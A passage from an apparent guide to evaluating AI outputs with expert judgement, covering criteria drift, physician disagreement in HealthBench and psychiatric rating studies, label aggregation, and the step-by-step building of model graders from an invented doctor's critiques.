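The unexplained verdicts are better kept as a separate group than forced into the others, because a few more batches may supply enough of them for the expert to see what they have in common. The count in each group helps the team decide what to fix first, although a rare failure that endangers a patient should come before a common one that wastes a minute.

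*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes a case at Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry. The team wrote notes on dozens of conversations, used a language model to sort the notes into types of failure, and counted each type. Three types accounted for over 60% of the problems: awkward conversations, failing to pass the user to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. The assistant got dates wrong 66% of the time when users said things like "two weeks from now". After the team built tests for such errors and worked on them, its success rate with dates rose from 33% to 95%. Husain advised the company and gives no sample size for these rates, but the case shows how rough notes can help a team find a fault specific enough to test for.

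### Criteria that change during scoring

Error analysis assumes that experts discover some of their criteria by reading outputs. The main evidence is a study by Shankar and colleagues, who built EvalGen, a tool to help developers create automated graders. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several checks for each, as code or as instructions to a model grader. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

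Nine industry practitioners, including software engineers, machine-learning scientists and startup executives, tried it for up to 40 minutes each. All had experience building products with language models. Most used the task of listing people and organisations from 100 tweets.

The participants ran into a circle. They needed criteria to score the outputs, but they also needed to score outputs to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift" and observed two kinds, each in five of the nine participants:

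- They added criteria when they came across a new type of bad output.
- They reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants started by failing any list that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more of the model's lists, they wanted to pass a list if most of its entries were proper nouns.

The two participants who scored some outputs before choosing any criteria found this useful, though it didn't stop the drift. One said that some of the rules they discovered weren't in the prompt.

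Adding a criterion usually means the scorer has learned something. Relaxing one is harder to interpret, because the two participants may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Another danger is that scorers hide the drift. One participant twice failed an output they didn't consider bad, to be consistent with their earlier marks. It would be better to change the criterion openly and rescore the earlier outputs.

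Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would make the criteria settle, because the criteria depend partly on the outputs. They compare scorers to judges in court, who keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. But the study involved nine developers in a single short session, so it can't show how long drift lasts, and it didn't test whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones. Most participants were working on a task the researchers had given them. An expert with 20 years of practice might start with firmer criteria.

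Szymanski's dietitians and teachers started with detailed criteria, such as limits on added sugar, but still added more after reading three outputs per task. Some additions corrected errors or filled gaps. Others described features that the experts had just seen and liked, such as a bulleted list of foods under the recommendations. Language models that wrote criteria for the same tasks also copied features of the outputs. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real criteria drift and how much resembles overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A rule about bulleted lists, for example, may fit the outputs the experts read but be useless for judging others.

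A team can check for this by leaving the criteria unchanged and trying them on new outputs, preferably from a different model. The expert first gives each output an overall verdict without looking at the criteria, and somebody else then applies them. If the two judgments often disagree, the criteria may fit only the old outputs.

The overfitting worry also affects when to write the rubric. Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write criteria before they see any outputs, so that professional standards come first. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar warn that reviewers with a detailed rubric may overlook problems that aren't on it. Both risks are plausible, but Szymanski and colleagues haven't tested their proposed workflow, and the warning isn't independent of the EvalGen study, since Shankar worked on both. A reasonable compromise is for the expert to write a short list of essentials from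 the task alone, put it away while making free-form notes on the outputs, and then compare the two.

### How far to trust an expert's reasons

Dr Osei's suggestion that the letter was too long was sensible but wrong. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that such mistakes are common because people don't observe the causes of their judgements directly. When asked for a reason, people pick a cause that seems plausible, so they are right only if the real cause is also an obvious one. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

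Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment in which people changed their opinion after writing an essay against it. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. An expert whose criteria have drifted may be just as unaware of the change, which is a good reason to keep dated copies of the rubric.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment doesn't show that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy, because researchers have confused the process of deciding, which people may be able to observe, with the psychological causes of that process. Even if this is right, it doesn't help much with rubrics. A rubric's author needs to know which feature of the output caused the expert to reject it, and the experiment puts that kind of knowledge in doubt. An expert's reasons deserve more trust when they point to something others can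 check, such as a missing deadline in a tax letter.

Asking for reasons may also make the judgement worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the tasters' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. The students were not experts, and a professional who is used to explaining decisions may be less affected. Still, it is easy to record the verdict before asking for the explanation, and to keep the verdict even if the explanation turns out to be weak.

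Sometimes there may be no real opinion to explain. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from answers people give without having a preference, preferences they make up on the spot, and errors caused by how researchers ask. In one dataset, the same person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, people scored how harmful requests to an AI were. When the same person scored two requests that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

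Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. A doctor deciding whether to send a letter also has more to base a judgment on than someone scoring a greeting. The finding is therefore a stronger reason to doubt verdicts about tone than verdicts about a dose. Rescoring and rewording can expose an unstable opinion, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that these methods can't detect a rater who misunderstands the question the same way every time. Detecting that requires a second person or a conversation about what the question means.

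If an expert's stated criteria captured their judgement well, giving a model those criteria should help it predict the expert's scores. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this with nine experts in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals based on patents. The experts later filled in a questionnaire about their background and criteria. The researchers adapted a language model to each expert with a few scored examples and the expert's background, then tried adding the stated criteria.

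The criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts, by 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points. They made no difference for one and improved the predictions for another. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts' scores depended partly on tacit knowledge, and that the criteria may have been later rationalisations. The model was also better at matching scores for technical validity (36%) than for innovativeness (4%), and a reader can't judge innovativeness from the proposal alone.

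These explanations are reasonable, but the model may be part of the problem. Llama 3.1 8B was small and already old in 2026, and even without the criteria it matched only 20% to 39% of each expert's scores. A stronger model might have made better use of the same criteria. The experts' scores also changed over time. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, though the rest had moved by just one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so this check may have covered as few as eight scores.

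### A valid label, but not yet an instruction

A label records whether an output is acceptable, so it can be valid even when the expert's reason is wrong or missing. Dr Osei was right to fail the letter but wrongly blamed its length. The second doctor's independent verdict, the repeated score and the edits that reversed the verdict all supported the label. A label with that kind of support can go into a gold set, with a note that nobody has explained it yet. If the verdict changes from week to week and no other expert shares it, it should stay out, however senior the expert is.

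An instruction to a grader has to specify what to look for in outputs the expert has never seen. "Fail letters that feel wrong" doesn't do that. Turning the expert's first guess into a rule against long letters could be worse, because the grader would reject good long letters and pass short ones that left nobody responsible for the blood test.

Even a clearly stated criterion may not produce a working check. In a separate test of EvalGen, Shankar and colleagues used a model to extract information from 84 doctor-patient conversations and marked 27 of the outputs bad. They then chose three criteria, including the absence of personal information. The checks EvalGen selected caught a third of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones.

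Until someone finds the reason for a verdict, the team can keep sending similar outputs to the expert. It can also try to train a grader on the expert's labels alone, but the grader may learn to detect something that tends to accompany the fault, such as length, rather than the fault itself.

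## What can be done when experts disagree?

In the invented hospital, a second doctor also rejected Dr Osei's letter. If she had approved it, the team would have had conflicting verdicts from two qualified doctors and no obvious way to choose between them. Some of the best evidence about such conflicts comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025 along with tens of thousands of individual judgements by physicians.

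### How physicians' criteria become a score

OpenAI developed HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health, with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The AI system being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and a model grader checks that reply against physician-written criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,562 criteria. Most apply to a single conversation, while another 34, called consensus criteria, cover behaviour that matters in many conversations, such as referring emergencies.

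Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors or dangerous advice. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation, give the formula:

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose a user reports chest pain. A reply earns 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for advising them not to drive and 6 for asking about other symptoms, and loses 8 for recommending an unsafe dose of aspirin. A reply that gives both pieces of advice but doesn't ask about other symptoms scores 14 of the 20 possible points, or 0.70. If it also recommends the unsafe dose, it scores 6/20, or 0.30. OpenAI averages these scores across conversations.

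The point values strongly affect the score. With a penalty of 4 instead of 8, the dangerous reply would score 0.50. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one element above another.

The physicians didn't always reconcile their criteria either. Hisada and colleagues found a conversation in which advising the user to stop a medicine earned 7 points under one criterion and lost 10 under another, so no reply could get full marks. Another criterion took away 8 points for correct first-aid instructions.

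The original grader was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. OpenAI tested it against 60,896 physician judgements on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one consensus criterion. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, and physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.698 for a newer grader and 0.672 for the physicians.

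### Where the physicians' disagreement comes from

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the same 60,896 judgements. Almost every case was judged by exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, Cohen's kappa works out at only about 0.36.

The analysis mainly uses variance decomposition, which divides the variation in scores among its possible causes. Here, "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0. If some physicians say "met" much more often than others, knowing who judged a case helps predict the label, and the method assigns that part of the variation to the physician. It also assigns a part to the criterion, and the remainder is the residual.

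| Source of variation | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are easier to meet |
| Residual | 81.8% | The particular reply, how it fits the criterion, and how a physician judged it that day |

Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the disagreement by treating the whole residual as noise. Some replies meet a criterion that others miss, and this adds to the residual even when both physicians agree. A rough calculation from the 22.5% figure suggests that disagreement over particular cases makes up about 60 of the 82 percentage points, and real differences between replies make up the rest.

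A few strict physicians or bad criteria can't explain most of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and no two medical specialties differed reliably.

Physicians disagreed most often about borderline replies. They disagreed in 1.9% of cases where the replies had near-unanimous approval, but in 38.5% where physicians marked fewer than half the criteria as met. This pattern is partly circular, because a split vote pulls a reply's approval rate towards the middle. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the case in question from the approval rate, reply quality explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

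Physicians had separately labeled some of the users' messages by the kind of uncertainty each involved, and these labels were a more useful clue.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference to how much physicians disagreed. One possible reason is that two physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a reply should admit it, but if the message leaves out the patient's age, each may imagine a different patient. Nobody tested this by supplying the missing facts and having the physicians score the replies again, and the three groups may differ in other ways, including which criteria applied. The labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

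No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. It could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Disagreement also limits how well any grader can score. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 comes more from this limit than from a weakness in the model. If two physicians judged every case, both would mark the criterion as met in about 66% of cases and as not met in about 12%, and they would split on the rest. A grader that matched every unanimous verdict and called every split case "not met" would have a macro F1 of about 0.86. Physicians sometimes agree by chance, so the practical limit is lower, but the model's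 mistakes may still account for part of the gap.

### Three psychiatrists, three standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked experts why they disagreed; HealthBench contains no such interviews with its physicians. Three certified psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

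| Quality | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |

All eight intraclass correlations were between 0.09 and 0.30, and Jafari and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as poor. Raters disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicide, and least about answers on ADHD.

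In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to safe answers that offered little else. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a cold, generic answer might drive them away. Expert C emphasised cultural context and was the strictest overall.

The experts' disagreement about boundaries was especially clear. Expert C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few did, and Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

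People's explanations of their own judgements can be wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, but anyone can check Expert C's explanation by searching the answers for the reminder. It is less clear whether Expert C, a psychiatrist, thought the answers were unusually dangerous or unusually safe, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but interprets Expert C's high harm scores as meaning more harm.

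The correlations may also make the disagreement look larger than it was. An intraclass correlation is low when the outputs are similar in quality, because there is little difference for raters to detect. On average, the three scores for an answer were only about half a point from their mean.

For boundaries, Jafari and colleagues go too far in concluding that the disagreement is a matter of principle that better calibration couldn't resolve. With a more specific rubric, the psychiatrists could score separately whether the answer includes a reminder that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help, and they would probably agree on both. They might still disagree about whether the reminder should be compulsory, but the chatbot's developer could then decide that openly as a matter of policy.

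*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that detailed questions help. Six clinicians, including trainees, scored mental health conversations using a rubric with 47 components. Pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 89.4% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on autonomy and boundaries, but only 65.7% of the time on the severity of suicide risk. These are raw percentages, so they aren't directly comparable with the psychiatrists' correlations.

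### Disagreement as noise or as information

In *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat unwanted variation between professional judgements as a defect. For example, a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty. Borgohain and Mariathas explain the book's distinction between several kinds of noise. Level noise means that one person is generally stricter than another. Pattern noise means that people react differently to particular cases, and occasion noise means that the same person judges differently at different times.

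If disagreement is noise, statistics can reduce it. Dawid and Skene published an influential method in 1979, which estimates each rater's errors without knowing the correct labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the calculation, which works roughly like this for pass-or-fail scores:

1. Guess the correct label for each output, for instance by majority vote.
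2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each rater passes good outputs and how often they pass bad ones.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good, so that votes from more accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose half of all outputs are good. Two lenient raters each pass 95% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones, while a careful rater passes 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. Now suppose both lenient raters pass an output and the careful rater fails it. The chance of these votes is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.09, if the output is good, and 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.90, or about 0.32, if it is bad. The output therefore has only a 22% chance of being good, although the majority passed it.

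The method assumes that each output has one correct label and that raters make their mistakes independently. If the two lenient raters trained together and make the same mistakes, the calculation may overestimate their accuracy because they agree, and give the careful rater's votes less weight. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that language models with shared training data also violate the independence assumption. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, reduces this risk by fixing the labels of a gold set in advance and using them to estimate each rater's errors.

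If the method were applied to the psychiatrists, it would treat Expert C's standard for boundaries as a series of mistakes. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty objected to this reasoning in 2015, arguing that the single correct label is often a myth. They traced disagreement to ambiguous content, unclear guidelines, and differences between raters. Barbara Plank later questioned evaluating against a single label, according to *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026). Researchers now call differences that reflect real ambiguity or point of view "human label variation."

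Researchers can keep this variation and still reject some labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts labels that result from carelessness or misunderstood instructions as errors. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to error.

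*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a way to combine the two views by separating what a rater believes the correct label to be from how consistently the rater expresses that belief. A psychiatrist who gives the same answer a 2 on Monday and a 4 on Friday is inconsistent, and averaging several scores would help. If the psychiatrist gives it a 2 both times because it lacks a disclaimer, averaging that score with other experts' scores would hide the reason for it. A consistent belief can still be false, so two doctors who disagree about whether two drugs interact should check the evidence.

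### What each remedy keeps and loses

| Remedy | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying missing context | Independent verdicts on a clearer question | A test of how the AI handles a vague request |
| Sharper criteria | Verdicts that other people can check | Attention to faults that nobody foresaw |
| Discussion | The experts' reasons | Independence |
| Majority vote | The most common verdict | The minority's verdict and reasons |
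| Final arbiter | One standard throughout | Views the arbiter doesn't share |
| Reporting the spread | Every verdict | A single label for testing or training |

When experts disagree because they are making different assumptions, the best first step is to supply context. The evaluator can't always add it to the user's message, because they may want to know whether the AI asks for what is missing. In that case, the evaluator can still tell the raters what kind of patient to imagine.

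More precise criteria help when experts interpret the same words differently, but rewording a criterion can also change what it requires. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, studied HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark based on clinicians' own chats. Some of its criteria award full points for "at least one of the following". Splitting these into separate items lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8 to 16 percentage points, without changing the ranking of the six models tested. The physicians who wrote these criteria may have meant that one item was enough, so the split version isn't necessarily better.

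Precise criteria can also miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted medical errors into replies and found that the score under HealthBench's criteria often stayed the same. In one example, the dose was a hundred times too high. Experts should therefore give an overall verdict as well as checking each criterion. They will still sometimes disagree. In the same study, pairs of clinical reviewers agreed only 69.2% of the time on whether an inserted error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

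For factual questions, published evidence can sometimes replace a vote among experts. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines, using a language model and some manual checks. Guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. The contradicted criteria are worth rechecking even if every physician on the panel agrees with them.

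Discussion works well when one expert has overlooked something. It raised agreement among OpenAI's researchers when they compared summaries, but Jafari and colleagues warn that longer discussions may produce conformity instead of better judgement. A sensible compromise is to record independent scores first, discuss only the disagreements, and keep the scores from before and after discussion.

Majority voting is simple and common. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged each criterion independently, and the majority verdict became the reference label. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), one more physician's rating settled 91.6% of the answers that had no consensus. But an extra vote nearly always breaks a tie, so this figure is weak evidence that the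 labels are right. If 60% of qualified experts would pass an output, a random panel of three would fail it 35% of the time.

A final arbiter can correct oversights and apply one standard throughout, much like a product team's single principal expert. How well this works depends largely on which cases reach the arbiter. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), a criterion goes back to the clinician if at least two of three model graders disagree with the clinician's rating, and the clinician's second decision is final. This catches slips efficiently, but it misses mistakes that the models share with the clinician and may push the clinician towards the models' view.

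Settling disagreements also makes graders look better. In the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of judgements before a physician-led group settled the differences. All nine graders that Hisada and colleagues tested agreed with the settled labels more closely than the physicians had agreed with each other. The comparison isn't quite fair, because another physician would probably also agree more with the settled labels than with one colleague's initial judgements.

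Some teams avoid the problem by dropping contested cases. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested their model grader only on 576 pairs of answers where every clinician preferred the same one or called them equal. This gives clean labels but can't show how the grader behaves when the choice is difficult. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care, keeps the contested cases. It measures accuracy where physicians agree and, where they don't, how well a model's answers reflect the physicians' uncertainty.

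Reporting the spread means publishing how many experts chose each verdict. If two doctors score 100 letters, both pass 70, both fail 12 and they split on 18, the hospital can report a pass rate of 70% to 88%, depending on whose standard it adopts. Two raters are too few to show how opinion divides on any one letter, and adding more raises the cost. Jafari and colleagues also recommend asking experts to declare their clinical approach before they score, and sending the outputs with the most disagreement to a human for review.

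If the second doctor had passed Dr Osei's letter, the hospital could have started by asking her who she thought would arrange the blood test. She might have assumed that the hospital always does it, in which case the raters needed more context. She might have missed the ambiguity, which a short discussion would fix. Or she might believe that any competent family doctor would know to arrange the test. The hospital would then have to decide how explicit its letters should be, and it should keep her original verdict on file in case other family doctors agree with her.

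## How are manual scores turned into an automated grader?

To score outputs that an expert hasn't read, a team builds a program to predict the scores the expert would give. The team then checks the program against expert scores that weren't used to build it.

### The procedure

The steps below follow common practice in machine learning and much of the advice in hamel.dev's guide to model graders. The example is again the invented hospital where Dr Osei scores AI-written letters to family doctors.

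1. Collect outputs that include real failures. The hospital gathers 200 draft letters. For rare situations, such as a patient whose test results have gone missing, it can invent the patient's record, but the AI should still write the letter, so that any faults are its own.
2. Have people score the outputs before they see any machine score. Dr Osei passes or fails each letter and writes a critique.
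3. Divide the labels into three parts. Twenty letters supply examples for the grader's instructions, 80 form a development set for trying out different versions, and 100 form a test set that stays untouched until the end. Letters about the same patient go into the same part, so that the test set doesn't contain near-copies of letters the team has already studied.
4. Use fixed rules wherever they are enough. A few lines of code can check that a letter has a date and a phone number, and they will give the same answer every time.
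5. Write the grader's instructions from the critiques.
6. Run the grader on the development set and compare its verdicts with the expert's.
7. Read every disagreement and decide whether the grader, the label or the rubric is at fault. Correct whichever it is, and go back to step 6.
8. When the disagreements no longer reveal anything new, run the grader once on the test set.

Suppose 22 of the 100 test letters mention a follow-up with nobody responsible for it. The grader catches 19 of them and also fails 4 good letters. It agrees with Dr Osei on 93 letters, but a grader that passed everything would agree on 78. When passes and failures are unequal in number, hamel.dev recommends reporting precision and recall instead of agreement. Recall is the share of bad letters that the grader caught (19 of 22, or 86%), and precision is the share of its "fail" verdicts that were right (19 of 23, or 83%).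 How high these figures need to be depends on what the hospital wants the grader to do.

The team should use the test set only once, because choosing the version that scores best on it makes that version look better than it is. If a team tested 20 graders on the same 50 outputs, and each had a true accuracy of 80%, the best one would score about 90% by luck, assuming the graders made their mistakes independently. Versions of the same instructions share many mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but a team that revises its grader after seeing the test result still needs fresh labels for the next test.

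The guide also advises fixing obvious faults in the product before building a grader. The hospital could tell its AI to name whoever is responsible for each follow-up. A grader would still help catch the fault if it came back, for example after a change of model.

### One failure, from critique to instruction

One of Dr Osei's critiques reads "Who does the test? Me or the hospital?" The engineers turn it into a first instruction: "Fail the letter if it does not say whether the hospital or the family doctor is responsible for each follow-up." On the development set, the grader and Dr Osei disagree about several letters, including these three:

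| Words in the letter | Dr Osei | Grader | What was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat blood test in two weeks" | Fail | Pass | The grader, which read the words as a request to the family doctor |
| "The district nurse will check the wound on Friday" | Pass | Fail | The rubric, which allowed only for the hospital and the family doctor |
| "Kidney function to be rechecked", on page 2 | Pass | Fail | The label, because Dr Osei had overlooked the sentence |

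The engineers found that the third label was wrong by mixing the letter into a new batch without mentioning the grader's verdict. Dr Osei marked it as a fail. The batch also included letters on which Dr Osei and the grader had agreed, so that the team could find mistakes both had made.

After a few rounds, the instruction looks like this:

> List every future action the letter mentions, such as a test, an appointment or a change of medicine. For each one, quote the words that show who will arrange it, whether that is the family doctor, the hospital, the patient or anyone else the letter identifies. "Please arrange a blood test" is clear, because it asks the reader to act. "A blood test should follow" and "Repeat blood test in two weeks" are not, because the reader might think the hospital will do it. Ignore the letter's length and style. Explain your reasoning, then fail the letter if any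 action has nobody responsible for it. Otherwise, pass it.

The engineers give the grader a few of the 20 example letters, with Dr Osei's verdicts and critiques. According to hamel.dev, a critique should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand, and the grader should get the same background information as the expert. If Dr Osei knows which tests the hospital always arranges itself, the engineers need to give the grader that information too.

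Honeycomb's grader for database queries was built in much the same way. Phillip Carter's critique of the "slowest trace" query, which failed to group its results by trace, went into the grader's instructions as a worked example. In another example, the request was for hourly counts, but the query covered only one hour, too short to show a pattern from one hour to the next. The instructions told the model to write its critique before its verdict, as Carter's examples did. After three rounds of revision, the model and Carter agreed more than 90% of the time on a set in which about half the queries were bad. Because they reached this agreement while revising the instructions, it may overstate how well the grader performs.

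Sometimes a disagreement between experts and the grader raises the question of what the standard should be. One of AISI's long-form science tasks asks a model how to modify the genes of a petunia. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink report that experts checked a small sample of the answers the grader had considered feasible and scored more than 70% of them lower. Many of these answers proposed a generic vector (the piece of DNA that carries a new gene into the cell), although the rubric required a specific one. The experts had followed the rubric strictly, while the grader had been more lenient. Pencharz and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement if the experts decide it isn't necessary, or stating in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong if they insist on it.

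AISI ran the grader ten times on each answer and took the median score, but this can't correct leniency that affects every run. The experts also checked only answers that the grader had rated feasible, so they couldn't find good answers it had rejected. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the grader rejects some good answers when they use a valid method the rubric doesn't list.

### Why people should score first

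People tend to approve the scores they see. If the grader scores everything first and an expert corrects its mistakes, the work is quicker, but the corrected scores make the grader look better than it is.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines in New York and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt. Only some of the workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

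| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1, with the workers' labels as ground truth | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts with the label "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its F1 rose only because the workers' labels had moved towards its own. A researcher using the assisted labels would also have concluded that data mattered much more to people's decisions about vaccines. The suggestions made most groups of workers more confident but didn't save time. Telling the workers that the suggestions came from an AI didn't help much either.

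The suggestions may have improved some labels by reminding workers of themes they had overlooked, but the labels were no longer an independent test of GPT-4. High agreement between raters wouldn't rule out this problem, just as it wouldn't rule out raters secretly using AI. Schroeder and colleagues studied crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and note that experts might be less swayed by suggestions.

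Other experiments varied only the timing of the advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge invented criminal cases with the help of a supposed AI system. When the system was wrong, people judged less accurately if they saw its assessment before giving their own. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, ran a similar test with trainee teachers in China. Those who recorded their own answer first had about 60% lower odds of copying misleading advice in full. When the advice was right, the order made no statistically significant difference, but the study was too small to rule out that judging first makes people less willing to accept good advice.

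In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants followed algorithms' recommendations more closely than almost identical ones from humans, and they were more willing to choose an algorithm's help if they could adjust its recommendation. A human reviewer may therefore make an automated score seem more trustworthy without making it more accurate.

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that the damage can compound when developers feed the corrections back to the grader as examples, because the grader then learns from labels that it influenced. The essay also objects to the usual alternative, in which an expert gives a long answer a single score on a complicated rubric without help, because the task is tedious and the expert may score inconsistently. It proposes that experts instead decide which pieces of information an answer should contain, and that a model then search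 the answers for them. This is a sensible division of labour, but the essay doesn't measure how well it works.

Seeing a grader's reasoning can also help the expert, as it helped Carter notice his own inconsistency. However, he was reading the model's critiques while the team was revising the grader, so some of the 90% agreement may have come from Carter moving towards the model's judgments. A team can keep the benefit without inflating the agreement figure by saving the expert's original scores before showing the critiques, and using only those scores in the test set.

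### Three ways to build a model grader

The procedure above uses a prompted model, which is a general-purpose language model given a rubric and a few examples. A team can also train a model on the labels, which can be either scores for single outputs or choices between pairs.

| Type of grader | What people supply | What the grader returns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | A rubric and a few critiques | A verdict with reasons | It may interpret the rubric differently from the expert |
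| Model fine-tuned on scores | Usually hundreds or thousands of scored outputs | A score, sometimes with reasons | A change in the criteria requires new labels and training |
| Reward model | Usually thousands of choices between two outputs | A number | The number has no explanation and no natural pass mark |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. It can teach a model distinctions that nobody has managed to put into words, but the model can also learn accidental patterns in the labels. hamel.dev prefers not to fine-tune graders, except small, specialised ones, and would rather spend the effort on improving the product.

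*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) compared general-purpose models with Prometheus, a family of open models fine-tuned for grading. On school essays, Prometheus's average error was 29% of the scale, compared with 12% to 14% for general-purpose models using the same rubric. Dev and colleagues think Prometheus did worse mainly because it started from an older, weaker model. The comparison is a good reason not to choose an old specialist grader, but it doesn't show how well a strong model would grade if a team fine-tuned it on its own expert's scores.

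A reward model learns from pairwise choices, like those OpenAI's contractors made for InstructGPT. It gives each output a number, r, called its reward. The usual way to train it relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

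Training makes the model's loss as small as possible over all the comparisons. For each comparison:

loss = −ln P(the output that the rater chose)

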